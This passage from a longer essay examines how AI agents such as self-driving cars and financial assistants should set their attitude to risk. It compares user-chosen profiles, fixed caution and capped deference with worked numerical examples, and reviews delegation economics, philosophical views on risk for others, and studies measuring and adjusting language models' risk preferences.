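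European governments have pressed Tesla about speeding. Sweden urged the EU not to approve the company's Full Self-Driving system unless it stopped exceeding speed limits, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading. In *特斯拉完全自动驾驶名称被收回*, a short November post on the Chinese site Sina, 枫叶群舞Puzza (2026) wrote that an update to the renamed software had cut the most a car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, and linked the change to support for EU approval. In a 50 km/h zone, that lowers the top speed from 75 to 55 km/h.

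A cap of this kind restrains the software but not the driver. In July 2026, US crash investigators confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden the system before a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, and the car hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Outsiders also have trouble judging how safe the profiles are, since the federal records of three more fatal crashes are redacted (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

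### Competition over bold settings

A company that doesn't offer the boldest option may lose customers to one that does. Suppose two companies sell driving agents with the same maximum risk setting. If one adds a bolder setting, it takes customers worth $5 million a year from the other and pays $1 million more in accident claims, while strangers suffer $8 million in uncompensated harm. The other company can win its customers back by adding the same setting, but it then pays $1 million more in claims too. Both companies are now $1 million a year worse off than at the start, and strangers are $16 million worse off. Neither company can drop the setting alone without losing $5 million in business.

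Holding all companies to the same limit would stop this race. So would making each company pay for the harm to strangers, because the first bold setting would then cost its maker $9 million and bring in only $5 million of business. Investment menus are already partly restrained, since a fund that takes wild risks eventually loses its own customers' money, and many of them leave. But Mad Max might save its user three minutes a day for years before it hurts anybody, and the person hurt might not be a customer.

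Tesla's history fits this worry only in part. In 2021 the company introduced three driving styles, Chill, Average and Assertive, according to Cristovao's *Tesla introducing Autopilot driving styles with 'FSD Profiles'*. The five profiles of 2025 include both bolder and more cautious options than these, and Tesla had already used the name Mad Max for an older lane-changing option. The history of one company also doesn't show that its rivals pushed it. It does show that a company will offer and advertise a very bold option while regulators are investigating the same software.

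### Profiles the user cannot change

Under the sixth design, the developer gives the agent a different risk attitude for each kind of task and size of stake, and the user has no say in these attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a financial agent might be more cautious than one that books restaurants, and more cautious still with large sums. Many people would find this natural. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a study by Binswanger in which farmers in India chose among lotteries that could pay more than a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were somewhat risk-averse, and they became more so as the stakes rose.

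This design protects third parties well, because the developer can fix a careful profile for driving and a relaxed one for dinner reservations. It fails when a task could fit more than one category. An email telling a broker to sell everything is a financial decision, but an agent that classifies it as correspondence would apply the wrong profile. A user can also avoid a rule based on stakes by splitting up a large request. If trades above $10,000 trigger more caution, someone with $50,000 to gamble can ask for ten trades of $5,000, so the developer has to count the running total.

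Giving an agent one fixed risk profile for all users and tasks is the easiest design to test and explain, and it prevents users from selecting a reckless version. But the level of caution that suits running a power grid would be absurd for planning a dinner, and it would frustrate nearly everyone. Users may then switch to an agent that takes more risks or do the risky task themselves.

A fixed profile also gives every copy of the agent the same attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that if a few companies dominate the market, they may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. The paper cites "flash crashes" in markets dominated by high-frequency traders as an example of what many fast, similar systems can do together. Agents that copy different people's risk attitudes are less likely to sell at the same moment, which is an advantage of deference.

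### Menus or individual calibration

Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer menus to agents that copy each user's attitude to risk. They cite the danger from reckless users and the poor data on risk attitudes. They also argue that we don't usually expect people who act for others to match their clients' attitudes, and that we rely instead on openness and clear rules about who is responsible for what.

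The danger from reckless users is a good reason for limits, but it doesn't favour menus over calibration, because a developer can limit either. A menu whose boldest option drives 15 mph over the speed limit is more dangerous to strangers than an agent that copies each driver's speed but never exceeds the limit.

Calibration makes the most sense when the agent speaks for its user and the user bears the risk. Someone selling their old car might happily wait weeks for a better price but never bluff about having another buyer. A choice between "cautious," "standard" and "bold" can't express that. The developer could offer more options, but the list would quickly get too long. A self-driving car with five levels each for speed, following distance, lane changes and cornering would need 625 profiles, and no driver would read through them. An agent that learned from its user could find the right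 combination without presenting a list. If the user's risk attitude matters to them for its own sake, each mismatch from a coarse menu also does them a small harm.

Menus of profiles are much easier to test than individually calibrated settings. To be 95% confident that a profile causes a serious crash on fewer than 1 in 100,000 trips, a developer needs about 300,000 simulated trips without one. Testing five profiles would take 1.5 million trips, which is practical, but testing a million individually calibrated cars would take 300 billion. The developer could test only the boldest settings the limits allow, but that is safe only if danger rises steadily with each setting. Following closely and cornering fast, for example, may each be safe enough alone but too dangerous together.

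The two approaches can also be combined, roughly as Clatterbuck and colleagues propose. Their agent starts from one of five broad profiles and then learns within a single domain, so it might become a little bolder about flights without becoming bolder about investments. Tesla seems to be moving in a similar direction. According to 凤凰网, the company is training its cars to suit the preferences of the people in them, but it won't let drivers set a top speed. A firm ceiling on speed would have to come before that kind of learning, because a driver who takes over whenever the car slows down near a school would otherwise train it to stop slowing down.

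## Compare the designs with numbers

A developer choosing between these designs has to weigh users' satisfaction against harm to strangers. There are no good figures for either, but an example with invented numbers can show which unknowns would change the decision.

### A thousand users and one possible accident

Every number in this example is made up. An agent has 1,000 users, of whom 710 are cautious, 270 bold and 20 reckless. Under full deference, each user gets 10 units of satisfaction a year. A risk limit lowers this to 5 for reckless users and leaves everyone else at 10. A fixed cautious agent also gives cautious users 10, but gives bold users only 6 and reckless users 2. During the year there may be one serious accident, which would reduce other people's satisfaction by a total of 5,000 units. The chance of an accident is 20% under full deference, 2% under the limit and zero with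 the cautious agent.

| Design | Satisfaction | Expected harm | Net value to a risk-neutral developer | Net value if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deference | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 8,200 |
| Deference with a limit | 9,900 | 100 | 9,800 | 9,702 |
| Fixed caution | 8,760 | 0 | 8,760 | 8,760 |

The limit does best because it reduces reckless users' satisfaction by 100 units and avoids 900 units of expected harm. Fixed caution avoids 1,000 units of expected harm but reduces satisfaction by 1,240 units, mostly among bold users who were endangering nobody.

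The last column is for a risk-averse developer who squares probabilities. Under full deference the worst outcome is 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000, and the 80% chance of avoiding the accident counts as 64%:

$$5{,}000 + 0.8^2 \times 5{,}000 = 8{,}200$$

Squaring values a gamble at what one would get, on average, by running it twice and keeping the worse result. On that basis, full deference ranks below fixed caution, as it does at any exponent above about 1.28, which represents only mild risk aversion. Fixed caution overtakes the limit only at exponents above about 12.8, which would mean treating an even chance of success as roughly 1 in 7,000.

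A risk-neutral developer would prefer the limit to full deference if it lowered the chance of an accident from 20% to anything below 18%. The example's assumption that the limit removes nine-tenths of the danger may seem generous, but the developer's preference doesn't depend on it.

The size of the loss from an accident matters more. With the chances in the example, full deference is best for a risk-neutral developer if the loss is below about 556 units, the limit is best between that and 57,000, and fixed caution is best above 57,000. Full deference could therefore suit an assistant that might send an embarrassing email, while fixed caution could suit an agent that might black out a city.

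Putting satisfaction and injury on one scale also involves a moral judgement. An accident counted as 5,000 units of harm cancels a year's satisfaction for 500 people. If the accident is a death, many people would say that no amount of convenience for users could make up for it, and that objection can't be settled by arithmetic. Others may object to counting the pleasure that reckless users get from endangering people. Leaving that pleasure out gives 8,800, 9,700 and 8,720, in the same order as before.

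### How many reckless users tip the balance

Since nobody knows how many users of a real agent are reckless, it helps to work out how many it would take to change the decision. Suppose each reckless user adds 1 percentage point to the chance of an accident under full deference, and 0.1 points under the limit. Let $n$ be the number of reckless users, with 270 bold users as before and $730 - n$ cautious ones. For a risk-neutral developer, the net values are

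$$\text{full deference} = 10{,}000 - 50n$$

$$\text{fixed caution} = 10(730-n) + 6(270) + 2n = 8{,}920 - 8n$$

Fixed caution is better when $42n$ exceeds 1,080, which takes at least 26 reckless users. So it is better even when only 2.6% of users are reckless, although it disappoints the 27% who are bold.

The limit, as described so far, beats full deference even with one reckless user, because it leaves everyone else no worse off. Real limits also stop bold drivers who have a good reason to hurry and interrupt people who were never going to hurt anyone. If the limit also makes each bold user 1 unit worse off, its net value is $9{,}730 - 10n$, and it beats full deference only when there are at least 7 reckless users. A developer who squares probabilities would abandon full deference sooner, preferring fixed caution to it from 13 reckless users and the limit from 4.

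Using the clumsy limit when no users are reckless wastes 270 units, while leaving it out when 50 are reckless loses 1,730. So a developer who doesn't know which case applies has a reason to start with a limit and loosen it later, even without being risk-averse.

### Why economists often favour a range with a cap

The limit's success is not due only to the chosen figures. Economists have studied a similar problem since Bengt Holmström's work on delegation in the late 1970s. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, treats that work as the foundation of the subject. In this problem, someone in charge hands a decision to someone who knows more but wants something different. Economists call the first person the *principal* and the second the *agent*. Here the principal is the developer and the agent is the user, who knows how urgent a journey is.

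In the basic problem the principal can't pay for good choices and can only restrict the options. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) writes it as a choice of the permitted set $D$:

$$\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[u_P(y^*(\theta),\theta)\bigr], \qquad y^*(\theta)\in \arg\max_{y\in D} u_A(y,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is what only the user knows, $y$ is the level of risk, and $u_P$ and $u_A$ are the developer's and the user's payoffs. The developer chooses the set of permitted risk levels, knowing that the user will pick their favourite from it.

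Suppose urgency $\theta$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer wants a risk level of $\theta$, but the user wants $\theta + b$, perhaps because the user ignores part of the danger to others. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual risk level and their ideal. If the bias $b$ is below one half, the developer's best policy is to allow any risk level up to $1-b$. The table gives the developer's average loss.

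| User's bias b | No limit | Best cap | One fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, the user's knowledge matters far more than control. Once the bias exceeds about 0.29, a fixed level does better than no limit, and at 0.5 there is no benefit in letting the user decide, even with the best cap. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) works out the best permitted set under more general conditions and shows that a continuous range is optimal when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. In *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), a principal deals with a series of short-term decision-makers, and a threshold is again best for small biases.

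Developers of AI agents can't copy this result directly, because the model has one user with a known bias, whereas a developer sets one cap for users whose biases differ. Even with one user, a cap restricts the user most when the need for risk is greatest. With a bias of 0.2 the cap is 0.8, so the user can't choose 0.95 even on a journey where the developer would want it. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) offers a partial remedy, which is to let people take more risk on one dimension in return for less on another. A car might allow more speed to someone who accepts a longer following distance. In that paper's model, such exchanges keep some discretion worthwhile even when the bias is so large that a principal treating each decision separately would allow none.

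The theory also assumes that people's wishes depend on what they know. A passenger who wants top speed on every trip tells the developer nothing about a particular trip by asking for it, unlike one who asks for speed only when someone in the car is ill. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) shows that a permitted range draws out no information from people whose preferences never change with the circumstances. A cap still protects strangers from such a passenger, but letting the passenger choose any speed below it makes no use of what the passenger knows.

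The basic model also assumes that the company can't charge users and that users can't leave. In practice, a software company can charge extra for a bold setting. In the example, a reckless user gains 5 units from full deference compared with the limit but adds 45 units of expected harm, so a charge that covered the harm would deter nearly all reckless users. Users can also leave, and a limit protects nobody if reckless users switch to a rival without one. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) extends the theory to people who will take part only on acceptable terms, and lets those terms differ from person to person.

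The assumption most likely to mislead, though, is that the principal is maximising the right thing. A company that bore none of the losses from an accident would compare only the figures in the satisfaction column (10,000, 9,900 and 8,760) and choose full deference.

### One user or a million copies

Even a developer that counts every accident in full has to decide how cautious to be. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that choosing how far to defer is itself a gamble, and they think proper alignment should respect the developer's attitude to risk as well as the user's. That seems fair for the developer's own money and reputation, but much less convincing for the 5,000 units that fall on other people. A developer with the risk-seeking square-root function would value full deference at 9,472, but the cyclist hasn't agreed to the risks that either the developer or the passenger is willing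 to take.

How cautious an agent should be also depends on whether it acts for its user or for the designer of every copy, a question Thoma calls the *moral proxy problem*. The earlier coin toss wins $1,000 or loses $750. If money is treated as utility, a user who squares probabilities values one toss at −$312.50 and refuses it, but values a package of 100 tosses at about $7,570, because the tosses together rarely lose money. The smallest package this user accepts is 16 tosses. So an agent should decline the toss if it acts for someone who will face it once, but should apparently accept if it acts for a designer whose copies will face it thousands of times.

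One user who tosses a hundred times can offset their losses with their wins, but when a hundred users toss once each, about 50 of them lose $750 and the winners don't pay them back. The designer's total looks safe because it counts one person's gain against another's loss. Unless the developer pools the results, as an insurer would, each user still faces a gamble they would have refused.

Thoma's rescue centre is a better case for the designer's view. Before anyone knows who will be in which accident, a policy of gambling on the larger rescue gives people a better chance of surviving. Thoma's other example supports that view less clearly. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Thoma expects many people to stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Across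 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

But ordinary risk aversion can't explain the choice to stay in lane. Anyone who raises probabilities to a power below about 480, such as a person who squares them, would change lanes. People who stay put may be giving extraordinary weight to tiny chances, or they may be reluctant to steer danger towards someone new. A developer who recorded this survey answer as caution could build an agent that was much too cautious in other situations.

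There are good reasons on both sides of the proxy problem. Thoma notes, in favour of the user's perspective, that reasonable people disagree about risk and that letting each person decide is a neutral way to handle the disagreement. Users are also closer to what happens, since they choose to switch the agent on, may be in the car, and have to live with the memory of a crash. The main reason to take the designer's perspective is that designers settle thousands of cases at once, and copying each user's caution would require them to ignore the combined result, which they can foresee. But adopting that perspective also gives companies and governments control over decisions that many separate people used to make.

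Thoma argues that saying the agent stands for everybody doesn't settle the question, because someone must first decide whether to treat the problem as one choice or thousands. Developers who build such systems in the standard way, by maximising the average score on some objective, already take the designer's side, usually without arguing for it. In a shorter essay for the London School of Economics, Thoma allows that the right answer may vary with the context. It could sensibly depend on who bears the risk. Thoma observes that the objection that compulsory settings are paternalistic works only if the choice was the user's to begin with, and a cyclist's safety was never the user's to decide.

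Considering all of a developer's users together, rather than one group, can reverse a ranking in the invented example. Suppose the developer has a million users, in a thousand groups like the original one, and accidents in different groups are independent. Under full deference, it should expect about 200 accidents, with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of enough accidents to make fixed caution the better choice. If the developer squares the probabilities of totals across all groups, it values full deference at about 8,964 per thousand users, compared with 8,760 for fixed caution. The same developer ranked fixed caution higher when looking at one group. If a faulty update could cause all the accidents at once, the value of full deference drops back to 8,200. The limit has the highest value in every version of the example.

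### When nobody knows the person's attitude

The strangers also have attitudes to risk, which the developer doesn't know. Buchak's rule, mentioned earlier, is meant for this situation. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) gives the example of an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and mildly relieve a pulled muscle. We could reasonably choose either for ourselves, but Buchak thinks we should give the acquaintance ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely or we know that this person would take the risk.

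If we don't know someone's taste in ice cream, learning that most people like chocolate is a good reason to buy chocolate. But Buchak holds that we shouldn't apply the heat just because most people would risk it, when a sizeable minority would refuse. On this view, a developer couldn't justify a bold default by showing that the average user is bold.

The rule calls for the most cautious attitude *within reason*, which is less extreme than looking only at the worst case. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's rough guide to what is reasonable: caring about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half is close to the most caution allowed. The better half, with a 50% chance, then gets a weight of one-sixth, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.58. With that exponent, the example gives 7,808 for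 full deference, 9,646 for the limit and 8,760 for fixed caution.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution also makes people miss opportunities. They argue that anyone who treats exposure to a loss as worse than a missed gain is already assuming strong risk aversion. They also write that Buchak offers no justification for this asymmetry, but Buchak's 2017 paper offers one. Buchak thinks we owe people a justification whenever another choice would have turned out better for them, and a stronger one if they have ended up badly off.

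So Buchak's rule does count lost opportunities, but at a discount, and the dispute is about how large that discount should be. The earlier investment figures support Buchak, since the wrong portfolio harmed cautious people far more than bold ones. A market with better prospects could give the opposite result. In the invented example, treating everyone as cautious leaves the bold users 1,080 units a year worse off. The developer could avoid most of that loss by asking users about their attitudes to risk, because the rule requires deference once we know someone's attitude. Buchak leaves open whether we should also defer to an unreasonable attitude, so the rule doesn't settle what to do about the 20 reckless users.

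For some people, the riskier choice may also be the kinder one. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to take a riskier option for someone else even though it is worse on average, and finds this easiest to defend when all the options are bad. For example, a tenant has $600 and will be evicted on Friday without $1,000. Staking the $600 on an even chance of $1,100 or nothing yields only $550 on average, but it is the only way to keep the home. Once the agent counts the home as well as the money, the bet is also better on average, which explains part of its appeal without Hecht's claim. But that claim would also cover some bets that remain worse on average after such a correction. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* contrasts this with Jonker's argument that when we don't know people's attitudes to risk, we should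 be most careful on behalf of those who are vulnerable.

Other critics object to Buchak's theory of how to share benefits fairly across a society, which builds on the rule. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects two of the theory's starting assumptions. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that the theory can recommend choices that everyone affected would rationally oppose. A developer could accept both criticisms and still use the rule when choosing for one person.

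Mogensen's version of the problem matters to developers because they choose for many people at once. It involves two equally cautious people, Afryea and Beom-seok. Under the first plan, Afryea gets $1 million for certain and Beom-seok has a 10% chance of $5 million. Under the second, Afryea has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, while Beom-seok has an 11% chance of $1 million. These are Allais's gambles again, and both people prefer the first plan. But Mogensen arranges the lottery tickets so that, whichever one is drawn, both plans pay the same two prizes and differ only in who gets which. A chooser who adds up the prizes before applying a risk function therefore sees no difference between the plans. Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes to risk means applying the risk function to each person's own prospects before adding up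 the results.

In the example, this means a large developer can't take comfort from its size. Suppose the accident would hit one of 100,000 people who live near each group of users. Under full deference, each of them has a 2 in a million chance of being that person, and squaring the chance of escaping harm roughly doubles the weight of the danger, to 4 in a million. The harm then counts as 2,000 units instead of 1,000, so full deference is worth 8,000 per thousand users, compared with 8,760 for fixed caution and 9,700 for the limit. Adding more users doesn't change these figures, because a safer total for the company doesn't lower the risk to any one bystander.

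## Find out the user's risk attitude and set the agent to it

Buchak's caution about strangers applies when we can't find out what risks they would accept. A developer can usually ask its users or look at their past choices. It then has to get an AI model to act on this information, which is a separate problem because models have risk attitudes of their own.

### Where the information can come from

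Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss four ways to find out a user's risk attitude. A developer can ask how willing the user is to take risks in general, study the user's past behaviour, start from data about the wider population, or have the user choose between lotteries.

How reliable past behaviour is as evidence depends on how the developer learns about it. A travel agent could ask how early the user reached the airport for each of their last ten flights. But people remember unusual and unpleasant events best, so one missed flight may affect their answers too much, and some people will describe themselves as more sensible than they are. A trading app's records avoid both problems, but they show only what the user bought. If the agent assumes that the user also considered and rejected every other stock on sale that day, it will infer preferences the user never had. Population data has the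 same faults as the demographic defaults described earlier.

As with the drivers described earlier, people can say one thing and do another. Suppose a user says they like to reach the airport two hours early but usually arrives 50 minutes before the flight. Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open whether the agent should follow the stated preference or the habit, and suggest that it may depend on the agent's role. Copying the habit won't help a user who regrets always running late. But if the user is happy with when they arrive and has never noticed the habit, insisting on two hours will annoy them. The agent could show the user their past arrival times and ask which they prefer.

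### Holt and Laury's price list

Economists often measure caution with a price list, a series of choices between a safer and a riskier bet. In Holt and Laury's 2002 version, the safer bet pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. In each choice, both bets have the same chance of paying their higher prize, and that chance rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the tenth. The table shows six of the ten choices, with the value of each bet to a risk-neutral person and to someone who squares probabilities.

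| Choice | Chance of higher prize | Safer bet, average | Riskier bet, average | Safer bet if r(p) = p² | Riskier bet if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | $1.60 | $0.14 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | $1.66 | $0.70 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | $1.70 | $1.04 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | $1.74 | $1.45 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | $1.80 | $1.94 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | $2.00 | $3.85 |

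A risk-neutral person takes the safer bet four times and then switches. Someone who squares the probabilities takes it six times, and someone who takes their square root takes it twice. The last choice is between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85, to check that the person is paying attention. In Holt and Laury's experiments, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, taking the safer bet more than four times.

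The list gives only a range for each person's attitude. Someone who makes six safe choices could have any exponent from about 1.57 to 2.25. They could also be someone who doesn't adjust probabilities at all but gets less out of each extra dollar. The same answers can have different causes, as with Kate's and Tate's restaurant bookings, and an agent that assumes the wrong cause will make mistakes when circumstances change.

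A developer can write a similar list for the agent's own task. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, one itinerary has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and otherwise takes 16, while another has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and otherwise takes 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who prefers the first dislikes uncertainty. The agent can then offer gradually faster versions of the second itinerary until the traveller switches to it.

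### Why lottery answers transfer poorly

Many lottery questions use imaginary money, but Holt and Laury's participants were more cautious when they would actually receive the payoffs. Raising the stakes also made them more cautious, but only when the payoffs were real. An agent that learned from imaginary bets would therefore tend to take too much risk, especially with large sums.

How a question is worded can also change how cautious a person seems. People usually ask more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it, so the same person can look bolder as a seller than as a buyer. Holt and Laury's 2014 review of the research, which Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious differs between methods, so a developer can't correct for the method by adjusting every result by a fixed amount. The review also found little evidence that lottery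 choices explain the risks people say they take in ordinary life.

No single formula describes everyone's attitude to risk. One survey question asks people to imagine they have won €100,000 and can invest some of it in an asset that is equally likely to double or halve in two years. The investment gains 25% on average. If a risk function were the only source of caution, people whose function has an exponent below about 1.58 would invest everything, and everyone else would invest nothing. Somebody who invests €40,000 must have another reason for caution, such as valuing the last euros less than the first. Some people also buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore doubt that developers should build any existing theory of risk into an agent, and expect machine learning to do better if it has good data.

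### A single question with eleven answers

Asking people to rate their own willingness to take risks is much simpler and has a better record. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked a representative sample of about 22,000 people in Germany to do this on a scale from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing). According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's overall risk attitude. Traffic offences, smoking, choice of job and other facts about people's lives also predicted this attitude, and the researchers could use such reports to predict risk-taking in experiments with real payoffs.

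Dohmen's group also asked separately about risk in driving, money, health, careers and leisure. The correlations between areas were about 0.5, so people's ratings for driving explain only about a quarter of the variation in their ratings for money. One common factor accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's answers. A general rating is therefore a reasonable place to start, but an agent that relied on it alone would often misjudge how much risk the user wants to take on a particular task.

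Clatterbuck and colleagues propose using the question to sort users into five classes, which correspond to the travel profiles mentioned earlier.

| Answer | Class | Arrives before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default (average aversion) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

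The agent can later move a user to another class if the first one was badly wrong. This matters because a user who answers 6 on Monday and 7 on Tuesday would lose an hour at the airport.

Fixed hours are also a crude way to express a risk attitude, because one hour may be plenty at a small airport but far too little at a large one in August. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention an alternative, where the most cautious agent plans for the worst 5% of outcomes. Suppose getting from the airport entrance to the gate takes less than 50 minutes on half of all days and less than two hours on 95% of them. The most cautious class would then allow two hours, and the allowance would change with the airport. Nobody seems to have tested the five classes on users of a real agent, and Clatterbuck and colleagues call for more research on them.

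### Telling the agent or showing it

Users could also describe their attitude in their own words. *Should I State or Should I Show?*, by the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang, compares written instructions with past choices. Between February and April 2026, 296 adults in the United States completed their online experiment. Ellis and Huang excluded 23 people who pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions were useless (one wrote "select A"), leaving 267.

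Each participant chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. They also decided whether an agent should learn from their choices or from their instructions. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs, which showed what they actually wanted. An agent's choice could determine their bonus, so they had good reason to take care. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

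The agent given a person's past choices matched 74% of their new ones, compared with 71% for the agent given instructions. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes to less than half a decision in 13. It looks larger against the 65% that the model matched without information about the person, since instructions added six percentage points to that and past choices added nine. On easy questions, where one lottery was plainly or much better, the agent with instructions was wrong 5% of the time and the agent with past choices 1%.

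A developer wouldn't need to ask many questions. Two choices did as well as written instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal patterns like Allais's. Two easy choices did worse, presumably because nearly everyone makes them the same way.

The instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from their 13 choices, an agent using the description matched 73% of that person's new choices, about as many as an agent that saw the original 13. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. The two methods worked about equally well for people whose choices never showed an Allais-type pattern. Each additional pattern of this kind lowered the match by 4.1 percentage points with instructions and by 2.6 with choices, perhaps because such preferences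 are harder to put into words.

The agent with choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with instructions did better for 28%, and the rest got the same result from both. When one agent did better, only 56% of participants picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Participants who picked the agent with instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse.

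So a developer shouldn't leave it to users to decide how to teach their agent. The developer could collect a few of the user's choices, have the model write a description from them, and let the user correct it. The description would be about as accurate as the choices alone, and the user could read it. The agent would still need a rule for when the user's instructions conflict with their past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

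Ellis and Huang used lottery choices to predict other lottery choices, so the success of choices in their study is consistent with the poor record of lottery questions. Together, these findings suggest that an agent that books travel should learn from the user's choices between flights, and an agent that invests should learn from choices between portfolios.

### The attitude a model starts with

If the user gives no guidance, the model's own attitude decides. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments with different average returns $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, both in per cent. They described each model's preferences with the formula

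$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more caution. Every model was risk-averse, but $\beta$ ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B). Applying the formula to the Schwab portfolios shows how much that matters. Qwen would value the conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios at 7.64, 8.37 and 8.39, so it would choose the aggressive one. Ministral would value them at 6.4, 5.6 and 4.1 and choose the conservative one. A developer that switched from one model to the other could move its customers' savings from 80% stocks to 30% without changing any instructions.

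The models also responded to things that should make no difference. Adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the original two often changed how strongly a model preferred one of those two. When both options were identical, most models strongly favoured one position in the list, usually the first. A developer measuring a model's risk attitude should therefore ask each question in both orders, as Buchanan and Foster did.

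A model's risk attitude may carry over from one kind of task to another. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people tasks in drone navigation, hospital triage and investment. Each first rated how dangerous the situation was and then chose what to do, which separates misjudging a danger from being willing to accept it. Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception, xAI's Grok 4, was the boldest with drones and the most cautious in the other two. The models also varied less than the people did, so a developer can't expect to suit every user just by choosing among existing models.

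### Changing the model's attitude

The easiest method is to tell the model how much risk to take. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried this with six small open models and a standard questionnaire on financial risk. One version of Qwen 2.5 scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 when they asked it to be aggressive and 15.9 when they asked it to be cautious. Prompts can change a model's answers a great deal, but they are poor at fine adjustments. In a lottery game described in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), the model switched to the risky option at 97 to 101 tokens, whatever the strength of the prompt. Reasoning step by step made the model more cautious, and it switched at about 140.

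Developers can also give the agent examples of past decisions. Wang and colleagues put up to 40 in the prompt and found that the models matched a target attitude no better. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, 13 examples helped. The most likely explanation for this apparent conflict is that Ellis and Huang used Claude Opus 4.5, which is far more capable than the small models in the earlier study. That study's 2025 results are therefore not a good reason to rule out examples.

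Further training gives finer control. Wang and colleagues trained some models only to reproduce the right answers, and others to favour the right answer over the wrong one, a method called direct preference optimization. Across six target attitudes, the first group made the correct choice in 58% to 97% of new cases, and the second in 85% to 98%. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards two values of $\beta$, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new questions. They write that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors both fall just outside, though by too little to matter to an investor.

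These successes all involved choices between gambles or investments, much like those in the training data. When Wang and colleagues gave their retrained models a questionnaire covering several parts of life, answers about finance changed much more than answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life. Adjusting a model's risk attitude may therefore mostly affect choices like those it was trained on, even if its original attitude was fairly general.

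*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tried to make the adjustment broader by describing a whole character. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse" and trained four models to behave as though those statements were always in the prompt. Statements about what the model is like worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation. On new kinds of task, the best Qwen models trained this way chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for those trained on example answers. But on Google's Gemma models, training on examples did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model with character training was too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of caution.

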